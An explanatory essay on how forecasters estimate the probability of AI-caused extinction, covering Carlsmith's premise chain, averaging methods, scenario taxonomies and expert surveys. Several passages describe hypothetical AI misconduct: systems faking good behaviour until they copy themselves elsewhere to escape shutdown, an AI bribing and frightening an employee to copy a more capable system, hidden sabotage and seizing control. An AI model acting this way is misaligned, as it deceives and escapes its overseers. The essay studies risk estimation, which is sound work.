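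In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm. They would rather protect hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks and screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not AI is the source of the danger. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they announce regular tests of whether it can do open-ended research in the field. This work gives more attention to a possible route to superintelligence, but it does not answer Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier objection to extinction probabilities.

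### Hickman's reply, and the number hidden in a decision

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied in 2024 that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor's "negligible" is one example. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to such phrases, their answers varied widely.

Hickman also argued that probabilities are useful even without a clear reference class, because people can compare how they would change their estimates in response to new evidence. In one of her examples, a sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, moves to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only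 to 10.2%.

The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, gives a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original estimate. This mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible and that a big cyberattack would be worrying.

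Hickman's other main example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. The example shows that a group can usefully combine conflicting news into one number, but it does less to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasting works in geopolitics. Hickman thinks the exact figures for P(doom) matter less to policymakers than identifying the precursors of a catastrophe.

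Another reply is that people who refuse to give a number still assume one implicitly when they make a decision. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If each of 8.2 billion lives is worth $10 million, the measure is worth its cost if the risk is above about 1 in 82,000. A government that accepts those figures but rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

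The reply works only against someone weighing expected costs and benefits. A government might reject the measure because it has no right to impose it, or because the measure might not reduce the risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is true of many restrictions. Even where the reply works, the decision reveals only an upper limit on the government's estimate of the risk. The government above could believe the risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 billion.

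*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses such limits. It looks for the highest probability of catastrophe that a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth, rather than estimating the probability itself. People who can't agree on the risk might at least agree on whether it is above or below that level.

### Probabilities that evidence cannot settle

The 2026 LessWrong essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even a perfect reasoner could not find the one correct P(doom). A probability is canonical, in the essay's sense, if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at roughly the same value from the available evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid hitting Earth is canonical, although nobody has seen it happen, because astronomers who start with different opinions use the same orbital mechanics and each new observation bears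 directly on the answer.

According to the essay, AI is different because rival models predict the same evidence. A model in which AI kills everyone in ten years and one in which it never does fit the evidence from the years in between about equally well, so that evidence barely changes the odds between them.

The prior probability of doom depends on the framework used to describe it. The essay compares a framework to a programming language, in which some ideas take little code and others take a lot. Under the essay's rule, each additional bit of code halves a model's prior probability. Doom might take less code to express in terms of misaligned goals than in terms of institutions that adapt, which would give it a higher prior in the first framework.

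Suppose one group of models implies a 60% risk and another 1%. A framework in which the high-risk models are five bits shorter gives them 32 times the weight of the low-risk models, for an overall risk of about 58%. If the low-risk models are five bits shorter instead, the overall risk is about 3%. Adding moderate models does not necessarily remove this difference, because a change of framework can shift the weights of whole groups of models at once.

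New evidence could even increase disagreement. If a new model finds many software vulnerabilities, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than humans' ability to control it, while another may expect the warning to prompt regulators to act in time.

The argument holds for uneventful years before anyone has built an AI system that could kill everyone, but those years are only part of the evidence. Models in which AI systems learn to deceive their developers predict different laboratory results from models in which the systems remain obedient tools. Twenty independent results, each 1.5 times as likely under the high-risk models, would together favour those models by more than 3,000 to 1, enough to bring both frameworks in the example to nearly 60%. Twenty equally strong results in the other direction would bring both close to 1%.

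If each model is fully specified, everyone must agree on how likely it makes a given result. People can react to the same result in opposite ways only because "high-risk models" is a mixed group and they give its members different weights. They could reduce that disagreement by stating their models more precisely. The essay similarly proposes that rivals agree in advance on a precursor, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power, and on which way it would move their estimates.

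The mathematics also proves only that the gap can be large if the frameworks are far enough apart. Nobody has measured that distance for actual views about AI, so the size of the real disagreement is unknown. The essay uses Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as hypothetical examples, and Bostrom's paper covers the whole range of risks from 1% to 99% rather than giving a single estimate.

Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent, so any workable test for existential catastrophe will misclassify some futures. The question of whether every human will be dead by 30 September 2036 does not have this problem, because it has a definite answer on that date.

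The contrast with asteroids is also less sharp than it looks. Astronomers can determine how often large asteroids hit Earth, but the probability that such an impact would kill every human also depends on food stores, shelters and how survivors would behave, and there are no past cases of people facing such an impact.

### A single number, a range or no number

If reasonable models give very different answers, a forecaster might prefer to give a range. An imprecise probability of 0.03% to 4% means that the evidence does not justify any one number in between. In terms of bets, the forecaster would pay up to 0.03 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and would sell that ticket for 4 cents or more. At prices in between, the forecaster is not committed to doing either. (This ignores the difficulty of collecting a bet on extinction.)

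Unlike a range, a distribution shows how plausible each value is. *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* illustrates the advantage with a coin of unknown bias. After three heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives an 80% chance of another. Someone who remembers only the 80% won't know how far to change it after the next flip, because that depends on the whole distribution.

A distribution can always be averaged into a single number, but the choice of average matters. Someone who thinks that risks of 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally plausible has a median of 0.1% and a mean of about 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that scoring rules reward the mean, even though the median may be closer to what people intuitively consider their "true belief". The mean is the right choice for calculating expected losses.

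A range of probabilities is often enough for a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost 10,000 units, the safeguard is worthwhile at any risk above 0.01%, so it is worthwhile throughout a range of 0.03% to 4%. If the catastrophe would cost only 10 units, the break-even risk is 10%, so the safeguard is not worthwhile anywhere in that range.

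At a cost of 100 units, the break-even point is 1%, and the range includes risks both above and below it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) says a cautious regulator can use the upper end of a range and accept that it will sometimes overestimate the risk, while one that wants to avoid unnecessary rules can use the lower end. If the true risk is 0.03%, the cautious regulator wastes 0.97 units by buying the safeguard. If it is 4%, the other regulator loses 3 units by refusing. A regulator that wanted to limit its worst possible mistake would therefore buy the safeguard, but that decision depends on this preference as well as on the range.

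Ranges can also lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit, as the philosopher Adam Elga showed in 2010. Suppose someone puts the chance of an event at between 30% and 70%. One bet pays $15 if the event happens and costs $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet reverses these terms. Each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in the range, so the person may refuse both, even though accepting both guarantees a $5 profit. Considering the two bets together avoids this, but that is harder when the decisions come years apart.

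Giving no number is better than giving a range when the number would add nothing to the evidence. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* accepts estimates that people can check repeatedly, such as how often current alignment techniques fail, but objects to condensing such findings into a "15% chance of extinction". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests asking which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which measures would work under many conditions. A government can act on those answers if the measures are cheap or have other benefits. But it needs at least a rough idea of whether the risk of extinction is closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in a million to decide on an expensive measure whose only benefit is reducing that risk.

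Forecasters who use several reference classes should therefore publish the separate results as well as the total. The reader needs to know what counted as a trial, how many there were, how the forecaster weighted the classes and how much the method of averaging mattered. For Freitas-Groff's estimates, a short version could be:

One forecaster uses several reference classes to estimate the probability that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years. Past inventions that looked threatening give 0.6% to 6%, depending on whether 81 or 7 inventions are counted. Species that faced a newly capable species give 0% to 67%, with a mean of 7%. Other alleged threats to humanity give less than 0.06%. With most weight on species, the arithmetic mean across all the classes is 4%. The forecaster uses this instead of the geometric mean, 0.03%, because the weights express doubt about which comparison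 is right. Using species alone would raise the estimate to 7%, and using other alleged threats alone would lower it to 0.005%.

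## Giving the reasons behind a number

A reference class can give a forecaster a starting estimate, but it doesn't explain how a catastrophe would happen. A forecaster can explain that by listing the events that would have to occur and giving a probability for each. Critics can then accept most of the list and dispute one item, which they can't do with a bare percentage.

### Carlsmith's six premises

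The best-known list of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote as an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that, by 2070, humanity will permanently lose control to AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each probability below assumes that all the premises above it are true.

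| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek unintended power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Damage: some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of harm | 65% | 13.5% |
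| Disempowerment: this grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for timelines comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he does not explain in the report. For each of the next four premises, he gives reasons why the probability is below 100%. People might not need planning systems, because collections of specialised programs could do the same work. Alignment might be manageable, because ordinary testing would reveal many problems and a system would fake good behaviour only if it had particular incentives to. Smaller accidents might frighten companies and governments into acting before the damage reached $1 trillion. Even $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the disempowerment of everyone.

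The total is a product, so it changes in proportion to the probability of each premise. If the probability of disempowerment were 80% instead of 40%, the total would double to 10.3%. If it were 5%, the figure a group of superforecasters gave in 2023, the total would fall to 0.6%. Raising the last premise from 95% to 100% would add less than a third of a percentage point. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed the report, put that premise at 50%, which by itself would lower the total to 2.7%. He chose the lower figure partly because the values of AI systems that escaped control might be only slightly wrong, or even better than human ones.

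In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new probabilities for the premises. With the other premises unchanged, certainty about either timelines or damage would have raised the total only to 7.9%. Only alignment difficulty or disempowerment could have taken it past 10% alone, and either would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%. Otherwise, more than one premise must have changed.

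Two of Carlsmith's estimates would probably change together. Someone who thinks that powerful planning systems already exist should replace the 65% for that premise with 100%. They should probably also raise the 40% for alignment difficulty, because it relied partly on researchers having up to fifty years to make progress.

Separate premises also make it easier to see where evidence belongs and where reviewers disagree. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sorts its findings under claims that closely match Carlsmith's, including whether AI systems will seek power and whether humans would permanently lose power. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, Ben Garfinkel gave the whole argument a probability of 0.4% and Daniel Kokotajlo gave it 65%. Their estimates were close on incentives (80% and 90%) but far apart on alignment difficulty (15% and 75%).

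The list of premises explains Carlsmith's number, but it couldn't serve as resolution criteria. A judge could probably tell whether damage had reached $1 trillion, but not whether safe systems had been "much harder" to build. Carlsmith says the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market.

### How a long chain can mislead

People hesitate to call anything 98% likely, so adding premises tends to lower the total whatever the premises are. Ten premises at 90% each give only 35%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Kokotajlo's answers may show it at work, since his six probabilities multiply to 44%, well below his overall 65%. The superforecasters' answers show the same pattern at much lower levels. Their group figures for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their overall figure was 1%. (Some of that gap may come from combining many people's answers premise by premise.)

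In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low". He objects to the structure of Carlsmith's argument because he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Eli Lifland makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Lifland would rather ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely than how it could avoid one particular disaster.

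A forecaster who is reluctant to assign high probabilities will get a much lower risk by listing what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen than by listing what must go right for humanity to survive. For example, if survival requires five successes and each has an 85% chance given the ones before it, humanity has a 44% chance of surviving.

Carlsmith replies, in comments on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how many things it depends on. He also tried a version of the argument with three premises, assigning 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to disempowerment on a catastrophic scale. These multiply to about 5% again. He admits this is a weak test, because he was already used to the six premises and was trying to be consistent. Giving the short and long versions to different people and comparing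 their totals would be more informative. One person working alone can at least write one list of premises for catastrophe and another for survival. If the two totals do not add up to 100%, some of the probabilities are wrong.

The steps may also be correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies will handle AI competently. If they do, each of three safeguards has a 20% chance of failing. If they don't, each has an 80% chance. Each safeguard alone has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three fail is half of 0.8% plus half of 51.2%, or 26%. The correct probabilities to multiply are 50% for the first failure, 68% for the second given the first, and 76% for the third given the first two, because each failure is evidence that governments and companies are handling AI incompetently.

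Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional in this way, so the multiplication is valid. The worry is psychological, because people find it hard to imagine fully what they would believe after learning that four alarming premises were true. Correlation can also be negative. A trillion-dollar accident might lead governments to ban the systems responsible, making disempowerment less likely.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to disaster. Systems might seek power without meeting Carlsmith's definition, or somebody might build them out of curiosity despite having little incentive to. Carlsmith therefore treats 5% as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI and would add a percentage point or two. The adjusted figure still excludes people using AI to seize power. Lifland put the risk from power-seeking AI at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%,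 so treating the first figure as a complete P(doom) would understate it by 5–10 points.

A single value for each premise doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all six premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### What *Dissolving AI Risk* calculated

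The essay *Dissolving AI Risk* tried to take this uncertainty into account. It was an entry for a prize from the Future Fund, a grant-maker looking for arguments that might change its own estimates. The author asked 42 people for a probability at each of Carlsmith's steps, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence and left out Carlsmith's 2070 deadline.

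The author then built thousands of artificial forecasts by drawing an answer for each step from the range that people had given and multiplying the draws. About a third of these forecasts gave a risk below 1%, and 7.6% of them gave a risk above 35%. The essay's headline was that the risk is about 1.6% and that we probably live in a low-risk world.

A two-step example shows why the figure is low. Suppose each step's probability is equally likely to be 3% or 33%. The four possible products are 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.9%. Three of the four are below 1% because a single low step makes the product small. The arithmetic mean of the four is 3.2%, most of which comes from the one case where both steps are high.

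The essay's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n results, takes the nth root and converts back to a probability. In the two-step case this gives about 1%. For the survey, the arithmetic mean of the artificial forecasts was 9.65%, six times the essay's figure. The Future Fund had named 3% as a risk low enough to change its priorities substantially, so whether the essay should have changed them depended on which average was used.

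The arithmetic mean is the right average for the Fund's purpose, as it was for Freitas-Groff's estimates. As a reader of the essay pointed out, a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35% contributes at least 2.7% to the overall probability by itself, so the overall probability can't be 1.6%. Most of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, but a few high ones can still raise the mean substantially, just as the average loss from fire is substantial although most houses never burn down.

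The author's better argument is that the spread can affect what people should do. He imagines a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. A builder then reveals that houses wired by a certain bad electrician have a 50% risk and the others 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell. Similarly, if AI risk is probably either tiny or very high, it is very valuable to do research that could reveal which it is.

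But the survey may not reveal such a spread. One respondent might answer 50% because alignment depends on a lucky discovery, and another because alignment is either very easy or almost impossible. The calculation treats these answers the same way. It also combines one person's view of alignment with another's view of disempowerment, although people who are pessimistic about one are often pessimistic about the other. The spread in the results therefore partly reflects disagreement among the 42 respondents rather than differences between possible worlds.

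### Starting from scenarios

Carlsmith's method examines one route to catastrophe in detail. Another method is to list all the routes first. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways in which AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. Its five categories are killing intended by a state, by another institution, by individuals or by an AI system, and unintentional killing. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first that fits, so that none is counted twice.

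A story illustrates each category. In the story for the unintentional category, robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber human voters and consumers. Farmland becomes more valuable for solar panels than for food, and most people starve. In the story about states, military drones enforce automated "red lines", and each counterattack triggers the next. In another, a robotics company at war with its government releases a pathogen and tries to bargain with a private vaccine. In the story about terrorists, they rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until it works. In the last story, an AI system that runs a social media service bribes and frightens an employee of another company into copying a more general system for it.

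Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, because they aim to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. A forecaster who gave their five categories 2%, 1%, 0.5%, 1.5% and 3% would have a total of 8%, and a critic could see that only 3% came from AI systems that intended to kill. Carlsmith's chain leaves out catastrophes that people cause by using AI to gain power, but it includes permanent disempowerment without mass death. Critch and Tsimerman omit that outcome, as well as extinction through falling birth rates.

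Adding up a list of scenarios can inflate the total probability, just as multiplying through a chain of steps can deflate it. A forecaster who never gives any category less than 1% will reach at least 5% with five categories and 20% with twenty. Detailed stories can also mislead, because each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely. The social media story requires a taboo on general AI, a company that ignores its own system's ambitions, a source of cash and a frightened employee. Whether the bribe in that story would work should have little effect on the probability of the whole category.

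### Arguments and their rejoinders

Many people form a view by reading arguments for and against, without using a chain or a list. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes doing this after he agreed to advise an AI safety institute that Tsimerman was founding. He pictures the debate in layers, with people's first objections at the bottom, then the standard replies, then the replies to those. He writes that until recently his own objections came from the bottom layer. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI system would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone.

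One example of these layers starts with the claim that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI system. A common reply is that a system able to plan would expect this and behave well until it had copied itself elsewhere. The sceptic can answer that only some systems would have a reason to deceive people in this way, and that developers will be looking for such deception. Carlsmith takes both points seriously. The disagreement is then about how often developers would catch a deceptive system, and two people could give different probabilities for that.

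Gowers gives no probability of extinction and says he is too uncertain to try to persuade anyone of a particular position. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He also admits that he had avoided the subject partly because he feared that, if he came to believe in a 30% risk, he would feel obliged to do something about it. Readers usually can't learn of such a motive from a probability alone.

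Gowers's approach is a good test of whether a forecaster has examined a reason well enough to base a number on it. A forecaster who can't state the usual reply to their own main argument probably hasn't considered that reply. But the number of layers of argument and reply is weak evidence of which side is right, because one side may have replied last only because its writers were more energetic.

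### A survey of why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked AI experts which of these arguments they accept. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Respondents said how well they knew various technical terms and rated nine statements, which Field had based on objections AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews. They then read one of four randomly assigned passages and rated the statements again.

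About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks are generally overstated. Forty-two per cent thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about, and 35% thought people could always turn off an AI system that behaved badly.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and wanted researchers to take the danger seriously. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors)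 fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests, on thin evidence, that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement does. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with different goals would all find power and survival useful, had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried read more about safety. About 37% knew at least a little about instrumental convergence and 21% knew it at least fairly well, but Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

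The comparison between professions is weaker still. Every average that Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so the study probably included only seven of them, and most came through the fellowship programme that supported it. The passages had no statistically significant effect on opinions, but only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 for each passage, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Field instead takes the result as a sign of firmly held worldviews.

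The survey is more useful for identifying which premises experts reject. Those who say AGI is too far away are disputing Carlsmith's timelines, and those who think people could switch off a dangerous AI are disputing his premise about disempowerment. Because respondents rated their agreement instead of giving probabilities, the survey can't show how much either belief lowers anyone's estimate of the risk.

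### Four forecasters

Suppose four people use a shortened version of the chain to forecast an AI takeover by 2070. They estimate the chance that powerful planning systems exist, that some then seek power against human wishes, and that humans fail to stop them.

| Forecaster | Systems exist | They seek power | Humans fail to stop them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 95% | 15% | 70% | 10% |
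| Tom | 15% | 95% | 70% | 10% |
| Mei | 80% | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| Luis | 80% | 50% | 75% | 30% |

Priya and Tom give the same total for incompatible reasons. Priya expects the systems soon and thinks developers will nearly always align them. Tom thinks almost nobody could align such systems but doubts anyone will build one. If a company built one tomorrow, Priya's estimate would rise to 10.5% and Tom's to 66.5%. They might sign the same statement about a 10% risk, but they would want to spend money on different things.

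Mei's and Luis's estimates look much further apart, but they disagree only about whether people could regain control. Mei expects operators to notice the systems' first attempts to take control and shut them down, while Luis expects the systems to wait until operators can no longer stop them. They would gain nothing from arguing about timelines, but they could probably agree on an experiment that would bring their estimates closer.

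To be useful to someone else, a rationale should describe the mechanism, give the main premises with their probabilities, and state what policies the forecaster assumes. It should also give the strongest evidence on the other side and say what would change the estimate. Luis might write:

> If governments require safety tests but do not halt AI development, there is a 30% chance that AI systems permanently take control from humans by 2070. The most likely route is that companies hand much of the economy to systems that behave well only while people can correct them. I give an 80% chance that such systems exist, 50% that some of them then seek power, and 75% that humans then fail to stop them. Other routes seem too unlikely to change the total. With an enforced international halt, I would put the total at 5%. The best evidence against this forecast is that people have often restricted dangerous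 technologies after accidents, as many countries did with nuclear power. If operators reliably catch hidden sabotage in realistic exercises by the end of 2028, I will lower the 75% to 45% and the total to 18%. Otherwise, I will raise them to 85% and 34%.

Luis's current 30% has to be the average of the last two figures, 18% and 34%, weighted by how likely he thinks each result of the exercises is. He must therefore give the operators a 25% chance of success. If he expects them to succeed, his estimate should already be lower than 30%.

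## Asking experts for their estimates

Luis's forecast is one person's opinion. To learn what a profession thinks, researchers ask hundreds or thousands of its members the same question and publish an average. That average depends on the question's wording, the answer format, who replies and how the researchers combine the replies.

### Three wordings of one question

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The group collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI research venues, wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. It offered $50 for taking part and described the survey only vaguely in the invitation, so that people with strong views about AI risk would have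 no special reason to reply.

AI Impacts randomly gave most respondents one of three questions about extinction. All three began "What probability do you put on" and asked about something causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the deadline:

| Cause | Deadline | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
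| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so a consistent person would give it a probability no higher than the one for AI advances in general. Yet the median for loss of control was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the samples were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The medians were also 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control when AI Impacts asked a smaller group in 2022. The question about losing control probably drew higher estimates because naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine.

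Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines would one day outperform people at every task. The worst outcome received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. This category is at least as broad as extinction or severe disempowerment, and the question assumed very capable machines, so the mean should have been higher than 16.2%. It was probably lower because respondents had to take every point they gave the worst outcome from the other four.

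### A mean of 14.4% and a median of 5%

The mean and median for the 100-year question differ because most of the answers were small and a few were very large. These ten invented answers have almost the same mean, median and spread as the 655 real ones:

0%, 0%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 70%

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is 14.4%, and the single answer of 70% accounts for almost half of it. Changing that answer to 99% would raise the mean to 17.3% but leave the median the same. The median would also stay the same if the four highest answers were all 100%, so a low median doesn't rule out serious concern among a large minority. In the real survey, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, depending on the question's wording.

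The median better describes a typical AI researcher's opinion. The mean suits calculations of expected losses if every respondent deserves equal trust, but it is more sensitive to people who misread the question. In another part of the survey, about what drives AI progress, so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected a misunderstanding.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes only the survey's mean, not its median, and calls it a "14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", although respondents could also include disempowerment in their estimates. It then lists estimates from eleven well-known people, which range from under 0.01% to 99.9%, with a median of about 20%. This is four times the survey's median, probably because people who are worried about AI are more likely to publish a P(doom), and journalists are more likely to ask them for one.

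### Every task or every occupation

Wording had an even larger effect elsewhere in the same survey. AI Impacts asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be possible, whether or not anyone adopted the machines.

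| Chance that it is feasible | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |

Experts' dates for a 50% chance that machines can do every task and a 50% chance that they can do every occupation are 69 years apart. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. These answers seem inconsistent, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

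Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate could easily have led people to give later dates. Despite the instructions, some people may also have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone.

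The format of the question also affected the estimates. Half the respondents gave the number of years until machines had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do every task. The others gave the probability that machines could do so by fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. AI Impacts gave the two formats equal weight, so the much-quoted 2047 combines estimates of about 2040 and 2057.

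This uncertainty also affects the extinction estimates, which cover the 100 years after the survey, ending in 2123. Someone who expects machines to surpass people in 2047 is imagining 76 years of living with them in that period, while someone who expects it in 2116 is imagining seven.

### What has changed since 2023

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median answers to the two extinction questions that AI Impacts repeated did not change. Respondents may have thought that an earlier arrival made no difference to the long-run danger. It is at least as likely that many of them use 5% or 10% as a round number for "unlikely, but worth worrying about", and that answer would not change much with the news.

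The survey should now be treated as a record of past opinion. AlexChalk (2025) asked for something more recent in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that results from a 2024 wave "should be out soon". The AI Impacts blog has since added an explanation of the survey's methods, but its list of posts from early 2026 includes no new results. LEAP and the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues are more recent, but they covered different outcomes, so they cannot show whether AI researchers have become more worried.

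In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question that has no deadline. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than that of the human answers. This agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right, because the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included articles about these surveys. Kauk also averaged five answers from each model, which smooths out extreme answers.

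### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, gave participants months to consider their forecasts, while survey respondents may spend only a minute on a question about extinction. Hadshar counts 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI or other fields related to existential risk. In the first of four stages, they made their forecasts alone. Later they worked in teams, argued online, revised their forecasts and summarised their reasons in writing. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasons, and used reciprocal scoring to judge forecasts for dates after 2030.

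An AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction included any case in which AI reduced the population below 5,000. The median forecasts of the superforecasters and of about 30 AI experts were:

| By | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
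| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' 3% and the AI Impacts median of 5% are not directly comparable because only AI Impacts counted severe disempowerment. Several teams said extinction was unlikely partly because people in remote places would be hard to kill, but that difficulty has little bearing on disempowerment.

How much the two groups converged depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the first stage, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%, twelve times as high. By the end, the difference had fallen from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times as high. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts might have responded to arguments or to the news at the time, and that he would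 not put much weight on the change.

The medians also don't show how much the members of each group disagreed. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

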